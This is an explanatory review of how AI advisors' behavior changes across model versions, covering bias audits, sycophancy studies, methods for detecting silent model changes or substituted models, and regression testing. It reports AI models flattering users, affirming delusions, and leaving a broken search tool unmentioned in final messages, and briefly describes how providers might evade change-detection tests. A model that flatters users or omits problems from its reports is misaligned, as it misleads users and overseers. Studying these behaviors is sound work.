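Facchini reran each model only once, so the jump in Claude's premium could also be a temporary fluctuation. The year-long change in gpt-4.1 could be one too, but this is less likely because its two runs in autumn 2026 gave nearly the same elite premium (0.37 and 0.38).

### What the successors inherited

An institution whose model is retired usually moves to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each of the original models with its successor:

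| Provider | Old model and successor | Elite premium in euros, old and new | Cohen's *d*, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol | 12,966 and 24,987 | 0.37 and 0.34 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-3.7-flash | 32,141 and 21,051 | 0.42 and 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 and 75,055 | 0.24 and 0.77 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411, mistral-large-2512 | 24,084 and 19,691 | 0.23 and 0.51 |

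Every successor also favored elite graduates, but whether the preference grew depends on the measure. Mistral's new model gave elite founders a smaller premium in euros, yet its *d* more than doubled because the amounts it offered varied much less. OpenAI's new model gave them nearly double the previous premium in euros, but its *d* fell slightly. If an audit reports only one of these figures, a fund could misjudge how its new advisor compares with the old one.

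DeepSeek's preference for elite founders also shifted from the amount of funding toward the decision to fund. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about 30,000 euros more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about 9,400 euros more. Someone who checked only the amounts that funded founders received would have recorded a large improvement, even though the gap in funding rates had grown almost fivefold.

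The overall pattern of preferences differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That change is hard to attribute to the new model alone, because Facchini tested the DeepSeek, Google and Mistral successors a year after the originals. Both OpenAI models were tested on the same day.

### A bias that outlasts its evidence

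Facchini uses these results to develop a theory called evidence anchoring, which holds that how long an audit stays valid depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a bias is common to the class but the audit covers only one model, the evidence expires when the provider alters or withdraws that model, even though the bias remains. The institution is then accountable for its advisor's behavior but has evidence only about a model it may no longer be using.

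The elite premium fits this description well, partly because Facchini chose it for a study that needed a large preference present in every model. Such a preference is more likely than most to survive a change of model, while a quirk found in only one model might disappear with that model. Facchini also acknowledges forming the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds are consistent with the theory but don't independently test it.

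A separate part of the study asks how much warning customers get. Facchini coded 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six companies, as they stood on October 29, 2026. For models past the preview stage, the minimum notice they promise before a retirement ranges from nothing to six months:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given for the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
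| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; about 2 weeks for previews | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not yet generally available | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement so far |

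OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The promises are also easy to withdraw, since they appear in documentation that the companies can edit. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, is not in its commercial terms. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all let the company change or discontinue the service. Contracts that large customers negotiate privately may be stricter.

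Facchini sees two ways to keep audit results valid for longer. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence applies to those models as a class. Or providers could give customers more control by keeping fixed versions stable, stating in every response which version produced it, and committing to notice periods that they cannot change without telling customers. Regulators would then require a new audit whenever the model changes rather than on a fixed date.

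Facchini recommends that institutions using the models pin a fixed version where one exists and record which model answered each request. They should treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed server fingerprint (a code identifying the configuration that produced an answer) as a reason to repeat the audit. They should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules so they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

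Provider announcements alone are not enough to decide when to retest a model. No provider announced a change that would explain the shifts the study found in gpt-4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's server returned the same model name in both months. Only repeating the test revealed these shifts. Facchini therefore advises institutions to also check their models between announcements.

### ChatGPT-5, two months apart

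An alias can change much faster than that. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to people who are drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and began 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as staged UFO disclosures or a sense that elevators were obeying the user's thoughts. Graders checked every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

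Kirgis and colleagues ran their conversations through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark with the same 14 openings. SpiralBench's creator had tested models with the same names in mid-August. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but by October good behavior exceeded bad by a similar order of magnitude. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets.

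The reversal most likely came from ChatGPT-5 itself, although each test had only 14 conversations. Different people ran the two tests, and the October requests went through an intermediary called OpenRouter. But a change in the simulated user, the grader or the route would probably have affected GPT-4o as well, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months.

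The name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues write that the version had remained the same, but the model behind an alias can change while the name stays the same. Most likely, the product changed in a way that OpenAI's documentation allows for. The change was for the better, so anyone citing the August result in October would have been warning about behavior that had largely stopped.

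Results from the API may not apply to the app, even on the day of the test. In October, research assistants also pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT. GPT-4o's average score for bad behavior was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the app, where it was also about 40 times as likely to refer the user to help. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two and did slightly worse in the app. The two human graders agreed only moderately with each other, but the ratio of good to bad behavior was similar whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

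### A silent update, or a broken test?

When a repeated test gives a different answer, the test may be at fault. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a reversal in GPT-4o and attributes it to OpenAI, but the paper's own results suggest a different cause.

Liu used GPT-4o as a judge model. A second model answered tasks in one of 11 styles, for example step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline. A win made the program more likely to pick that style again, and a loss made it less likely. The experiment measured how much the habits formed on one type of task, *A*, influenced what the program then learned on another, *B*:

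$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

Here *w*<sub>B</sub> is the set of weights the program gives to the styles after practicing only on *B*, and *w*<sub>A→B</sub> is the set after practicing on *A* and then *B*. A value of zero means the earlier practice had no effect on the final weights.

In May 2026, eight runs going from text to visual tasks averaged 1.18, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave exactly zero. Liu had requested the same dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, both times and concluded that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update."

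An exact zero in every run is suspicious. The program picks styles at random and the answering model's wording varies, so two rounds of practice should produce slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences. The weights would be identical if the program never updated them, perhaps because the judge's replies came back empty or in a form the program could not read. In another part of the paper, Liu discarded a GPT-4o result as a "data artifact" because accuracy was exactly zero and so was the measure of preference, which means that all the styles still had equal weight.

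The requests also went through a proxy service called api2d instead of directly to OpenAI. The proxy could have substituted another model, changed a setting or returned errors while the requested model name stayed the same.

The strongest evidence against a version change comes from a later test. On June 27, Liu requested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, with five runs for each of two learning rules. The strong effect returned, with averages between 0.95 and 1.25 and no zeros. Liu takes this to confirm that the earlier zeros came from a version change. But if OpenAI had changed the snapshot after May, the effect should still have been missing on June 27, unless the company had also changed it back. A temporary fault in the proxy or the program would account for all three results.

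The paper also contradicts itself about replication through the official API. It lists one as completed, citing the DMXAPI results, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one. Liu stresses that the difference between May and June is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but this shows only that the two batches differ. Eight runs that share a faulty connection will all fail in the same way, and adding more would make the result look more certain. A silent update to the model remains possible, but a fault in the test is the better explanation.

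### What lasts and what does not

Other studies have found considerable stability. Facchini cites Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases common among managers and found its responses largely consistent between an early and a late version. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave moral vignettes to models on six platforms and found mostly stable moral profiles.

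Studies that compare successive generations tend to find more change. *The Moving Target* applies five tests of trust-related traits, some in nonstandard versions, to three generations each of the open-source Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Scores changed between neighboring generations by well over the paper's estimate of chance variation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models have become more concentrated with each generation. It also finds that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, moves the center of those values in different directions for different models.

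M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) tracks changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kaplan reviews this and other drift studies, including one by Kirgis and colleagues, and notes that none of them reports its resolution, the smallest shift it could reliably detect. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a small change in values is real or noise, or how large a change a study that found stability could have missed.

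Separating the direction of a preference from its size makes these findings easier to reconcile. Broad preferences that many models share seem to keep their direction. The elite premium is one example. Facchini also found that models gave women slightly more than men in all 16 runs of the original pitch, though the effect size ranged from 0.07 to 0.54. An institution can expect its next model to have a widely shared bias, but the old measurement of that bias's size may no longer apply. Weaker preferences, such as the one for French names, may disappear.

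Behavior that providers deliberately adjust seems to be the least stable. Examples include the reversal in ChatGPT-5 and GPT-4's sudden drop in answers to opinion questions in 2023. Some traits still carry over between versions. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, ChatGPT-5 flattered users about half as much as GPT-4o but still did so nearly once per turn.

A model's broad preferences may come from pre-training, while its manners and refusals may come from the fine-tuning that providers regularly redo, but none of these studies tests this directly. They also cannot show how many months an assessment stays accurate, because if two measurements a year apart differ, the change could have happened in the first week or the last.

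## How can an outsider tell that the model has changed at all?

To find out when a model changed, someone has to check it every day or every hour, so each check must cost very little. Since 2024, researchers have developed cheap checks that test only whether today's outputs differ from earlier ones, not whether the answers are good.

### What providers reveal

The easiest check is to read the version information returned with an answer. APIs commonly include a model name, which a developer used to confirm that Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. OpenAI also introduced a field called system_fingerprint, and a new value there could reveal a change in weights or infrastructure that doesn't show up in the model name. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tells its customers to use the field to monitor backend changes.

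In practice, the fingerprint field is an unreliable sign that the model has changed. Its value changes whenever a customer alters a request parameter, and OpenAI warns that answers may occasionally differ even when the fingerprints match. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes four requests to the same GPT-3.5 model that returned one fingerprint three times and another once. Differently configured servers were probably handling requests at the same time, so an unfamiliar value doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed that day. Another post, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, reports that the field was empty.

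A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, as Claude Fable 5.1's investment preferences did. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) graded what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive models since May 2024. None of the nine reports in its responses how it routed a request, and none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering is the one its safety evaluations describe.

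Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on several open-weight models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The models usually gave their family name and developer, but they gave reliable answers to fewer than 5% of questions about their size or quantization. A one-line system prompt was generally enough to make a Gemma, Mistral or Qwen model identify itself as Meta's Llama.

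### Change as a hypothesis test

An outsider is therefore left with the outputs themselves. Because answers vary by chance, comparing one old answer with one new answer is no use. The tester instead collects many outputs for a fixed set of prompts, stores them as a reference, and later collects a fresh sample with the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution:

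$$H_0: P = Q$$

Here *P* is the distribution of outputs at the time of the reference and *Q* is today's. The tester computes a distance between the two samples, then uses a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. To do this, the tester pools the two samples, splits the pool at random into two new groups and recomputes the distance, typically hundreds or thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a distance as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

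Such a test can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a change of a given kind. An hourly test at the 5% level runs 8,760 times a year and would raise about 438 false alarms on a model that never changed, so continuous monitors need a stricter rule. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds up evidence over successive checks and declares a change only when the total passes a threshold.

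### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this idea to complete passages of text. Its standard test uses 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The model continues each fragment about ten times, for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, which gives 250 continuations per sample.

To compare two continuations *y* and *y′* of the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token:

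$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The distance between the samples is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The distance is the average similarity between two old answers, plus the average similarity between two new answers, minus twice the average similarity between an old answer and a new one. Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model is unchanged, an old and a new answer will also match at about 12, so the distance will be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If old and new answers match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and a permutation test shows whether 6 is more than chance would produce.

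In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered five open-weight models by quantizing them or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its own text. Their test had a median power, or probability of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject can therefore detectably change what a model writes about others, so a monitor may not need questions from the user's own field.

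In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one company) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the original models for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from the originals. An endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it at a strict significance level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that its co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and says the company did not see the results before publication.

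These failures show a difference from Meta's release, not a change over time. To detect drift, a user would compare the endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones, which also works for models whose weights are secret. The main obstacle is cost, since sampling GPT-4.1 alone this way every hour would cost about $146 a year.

### Watching the probabilities of one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) is the source of that price estimate and describes a way to do the hourly sampling for $0.14 a year. One token with its log probabilities contains much more information than the token alone, because the log probabilities also show how likely the other candidate tokens were.

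The monitor sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate from request to request, because of the rounding effects that make answers vary even at temperature zero, but they do so around a stable average. After repeated requests, the monitor computes each token's average in the reference sample, *ā*<sub>i</sub><sup>(1)</sup>, and in the new one, *ā*<sub>i</sub><sup>(2)</sup>. The test statistic is the average gap between them over all *n* tokens that appeared:

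$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's moves from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 algebra questions 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one adjustment of the weights after one training example. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves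 compute by training only a small set of additional weights. One step of LoRA changed a model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The team then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Because the threshold was so strict, most of the 37 were probably real shifts in output, but no provider has confirmed one or said what caused it.

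The method's major weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and Cai and colleagues recorded in March 2025 that Anthropic returned none. Providers can also restrict access while a monitor is running. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

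### Prompts on the border between two tokens

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues get around the need for log probabilities by choosing prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. They call these border inputs. If the scores of two tokens differ by *d*, and no other token has a realistic chance, the model picks the first with probability

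$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update to the weights raises the gap by 0.02, a tiny amount:

| | Probability of the first token at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie: gap rises from 0 to 0.02 | 50.0% to 50.5% | 50.0% to 88.1% |
| Clear favorite: gap rises from 1 to 1.02 | 73.1% to 73.5% | 100% to 100% |

At temperature 1, detecting either shift would take many thousands of samples. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 multiplies every gap by 100. The tied prompt then goes from an even split to a strong preference, which a few dozen samples would reveal. The prompt with a clear favorite gives the same token before and after the shift, so sampling it doesn't reveal the change.

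Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens and a small change *δ* in the gap, the strength of the signal relative to sampling noise is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

As the temperature *T* falls, 1/*T*² grows. At a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter, so the signal grows without limit. Away from a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the signal disappears.

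To find border inputs, the monitor sends random, very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Exact ties between tokens arise from rounding and server noise, though in theory they should almost never occur. For most production APIs, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find a border input. The monitor samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. Every later check sends each of them three times and measures how far the token frequencies have moved. Each check uses several prompts because an unchanged 50–50 prompt will give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks, while five such prompts will all do so in only about one check in 1,000.

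The border method scored 0.9 on the same zero-to-one scale when tested on altered open-weight models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost. The border method still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

The live trial was smaller than the one for log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin matched one of them to a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, in January 2026. This confirms the method works on a live service, but a complete replacement is the easiest kind of change to detect.

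It is less clear how well border inputs would work on the strongest advisors. A broader search found them at 78% of 131 endpoints, but the team had chosen inexpensive models. The method fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token. It also requires a very low temperature, which GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not let users set. The theory does not fully describe live services either, since many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it. Chauvin has no firm explanation for this difference.

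### Substituted models

Many customers reach a model through a reseller or hosting company, which can save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 papers. An audit of three of them found evidence of substituted models at some endpoints. A customer of such a service could see an advisor drift even though the developer hadn't changed the model.

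When a reseller replaces the model on every request, comparing its answers with those of the official service can expose the substitution. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. Mistakes that the model makes consistently are as useful as correct answers, because the test measures agreement with the official model. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The test is less useful to someone who buys directly from the developer, because they are already using the official service and have no other reference to compare it with.

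Replacing only some requests is much harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If a share *ε* of requests goes to another model *R*, the customer receives the mixture *Q* = (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εR*, and it follows from the definition of MMD that

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

Diverting 20% of requests therefore produces only 4% of the distance that a full replacement would. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. By the same arithmetic, when a fault misdirected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in early August 2025, the distance across all traffic would have been less than a ten-thousandth of that for a full switch.

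*API-TAIL* (2026) does better by scoring answers one at a time. It measures how unlikely the advertised model would be to give each answer and looks for outliers. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. The method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. However, scoring requires running the advertised model locally, so an outsider can use it only for models with published weights.

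Tests for substitution also don't cover some changes that matter to people seeking advice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes changes in temperature and reasoning effort because a reseller that bills by the token earns nothing extra from them. A lower default for reasoning effort was one of the changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026. An endpoint could therefore pass such a test and still give different advice than it did before.

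### Alarms with harmless causes

A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning may also react to a new graphics chip. Leshin and colleagues' system sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it reported a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, so the system had detected a real change, even though the model itself had not changed.

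Some endpoints vary too much to provide a baseline. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the Kimi K2 model at several hosts in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable. A superficial change can also trigger an alarm. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had changed how it converts numbers into text.

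Hardware also helps explain a disagreement about log probabilities. The conference abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, reports that noise from running a model makes methods based on them ineffective, whereas Chauvin and colleagues find them more sensitive than anything else they tested. Cai and colleagues compared a commercial service with a reference copy that may run on different chips and software. In one of their tests, which used 100 questions at temperature zero, the text from various services never exactly matched the text from a local copy of the same model. Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint with its own recent past, so most of the hardware noise is the same on both sides. Their approach is better for detecting drift, but it can't show whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

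### Evasion and limited access

A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to detect the test. A stream of requests for a one-token reply to "x" is easy to spot. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognize known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues accept that evasion is possible but argue that it could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a method that avoids recognizable query patterns, but it needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison.

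The abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only detection "fundamentally unreliable" against a determined adversary. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which code and weights are running. This protection slowed their test server by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but it works only if the provider installs it. Evasion is probably a greater danger with unofficial resellers than with the major developers. The documented incidents at the developers came from accidents, announced replacements and product decisions, with no sign that anyone tried to fool a test.

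People who use a chat app have less information and control than API customers. They get no log probabilities and usually can't set the temperature, and the product may add its own instructions and memories to every question. They could still compare whole answers, but a full test like Gao and colleagues' would take 250 fresh conversations each time. Testing the model through the API is easier but misses changes in the product layer, such as the Claude Code faults of 2026. Terms of service may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

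### A change in which direction?

None of these alarms shows whether the advice got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

Quantization, which stores a model at lower precision, changes the model but can have little practical effect. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues found that the original Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and a quantized version 77.8%. Log probabilities can reliably reveal such a change, but few users would notice it in the answers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend running a cheap monitor often and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm.

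## How can one test whether the advisor's judgment has become worse?

The fuller investigation is a regression test, in which someone asks both the old and the new version a fixed set of questions to find what has become worse. The method comes from software engineering, where a regression is something that stops working after an update. Programmers run all their tests on each new version, partly to catch the return of bugs they had fixed. Each test compares the program's output with the expected output, and a single mismatch means someone has to look for a fault.

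### Why ordinary software tests fail

Comparing an advisor's answers word for word with approved ones rarely works. Two letters that correctly refuse a claim may not share a single sentence, while a letter may match the approved one except for a single wrong word, such as "eligible" instead of "ineligible". *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, therefore recommends checking what an answer means and using exact checks only where they suffice, for example on an amount of money.

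Testing each answer separately fails even when the answers are single words. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label online comments as toxic or not, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of the individual answers went from right to wrong, which is too many to investigate as separate bugs. Even updates that raised overall accuracy almost always made at least one correct answer wrong. Randomness was not the main cause, since 63.8% of the regressions were on comments that the model labeled the same way in all 20 repeat runs.

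The overall average can hide a decline on one kind of question. In a set of discussions among programmers, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore propose testing groups of similar questions, which they call slices. A test fails when the score for a slice drops by more than a threshold.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. These models are obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but an institution still has to test with the prompts it uses.

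### What to put in the test

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, frozen set of valuable test cases, drawn from an organization's main tasks and from failures it has already seen. The organization runs the set whenever the model, the prompts or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents the system uses. Public benchmarks can't replace this set because, as Badagi and colleagues point out, a model can rank first on a coding benchmark and still break a financial company's formatting rules.

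Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office ask an AI advisor whether households qualify for housing support, and the provider has announced a new version. The office can start with archived cases with known outcomes. It removes the names and the decision, supplies the rules that applied at the time, and asks the advisor to decide. Decisions that an appeal panel has reviewed are a better standard than the original ones, because an advisor that avoided a caseworker's mistake would be marked wrong against the original decision. But appeals tend to involve unusual claims, so the office also needs routine cases on which experienced caseworkers agree.

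Other items come in pairs. In some pairs, only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the claimant's name, so the advisor should give the same answer to both. Facchini's start-up pitches worked this way. Such pairs are useful when nobody knows the right answer, because any difference between the answers is a fault. But an advisor that approved every claim would pass all of them, so the office also needs pairs that differ in a decisive fact, such as whether a household's savings are just below or just above the legal limit. The 2023 test of GPT-4 on prime numbers originally lacked this contrast, since every number in it was prime.

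In a pressure case, the user pushes for a wrong answer. For example, a caseworker might write that she has already told a family they qualify and ask the advisor to confirm it, even though the family's savings are over the limit. OpenAI required no such test before it released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Each pressure case should have a neutral version with the same facts. If the advisor gets the neutral version right and the pressure case wrong, it can apply the rule, but the pressure changed its answer. The office should also include some users who are insistent and correct, or an advisor that contradicts everyone will score well.

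Some test questions should leave out information the advisor needs to answer them. If a claim doesn't state the household's income, for example, the advisor should ask for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, describes a simple test of this kind. The model gets a task that requires a web search while its search tool is broken, and OpenAI counts how often the model's final message doesn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left the problem out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

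Forecasts can also serve as test items. The office could ask both versions how likely each pending appeal is to succeed, then compare their forecasts with the rulings. Neither version can have memorized the outcomes, because they don't exist yet. The disadvantage is that the office has to wait for the rulings. Both versions also have to make their forecasts at the same time, since whichever answers later may have more information.

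Many testers also collect the old version's mistakes. OpenAI, for example, reuses conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether a new model repeats it. This shows whether a known problem persists, but a test made only of old mistakes can hardly reveal a regression, because the old version already fails nearly every item. Most items should therefore be questions the old version answered correctly.

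### What to count

The basic measure is the negative flip rate, the share of all questions that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined it for programs that classify images:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\}$$

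*N* is the number of questions, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the right answer to question *i*, and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is a version's answer. The term after the sum is 1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. Eight flips in 100 questions give a rate of 8%. Some researchers instead divide by the number of questions the old version got right, as in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). If the old version got 90 right, the same eight flips give 8.9%, so rates from two reports are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

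A new version will produce some flips even if it is just as good as the old one. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences are negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other gives a rate of 5.2%. To compare tests of different difficulty, they divide the rate by what it would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated:

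$$\mathrm{NFR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\mathrm{NFR}}{(1-\mathrm{ER}_{\text{old}})\times \mathrm{ER}_{\text{new}}}$$

ER is the error rate of each version. A result near 0 means the new version rarely fails where the old one succeeded. A result of 1 means the new version is just as likely to fail on questions the old version got right as on those it got wrong. For the two classifiers, the result is 0.052 / (0.783 × 0.217), or about 0.31.

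*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) also counts recoveries, the answers that went from wrong to right. Predicting which answers will flip would avoid the need to run the whole test, but *No Universal Signal* found no sign that predicts this universally.

For an advisor that states how sure it is, testers can use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

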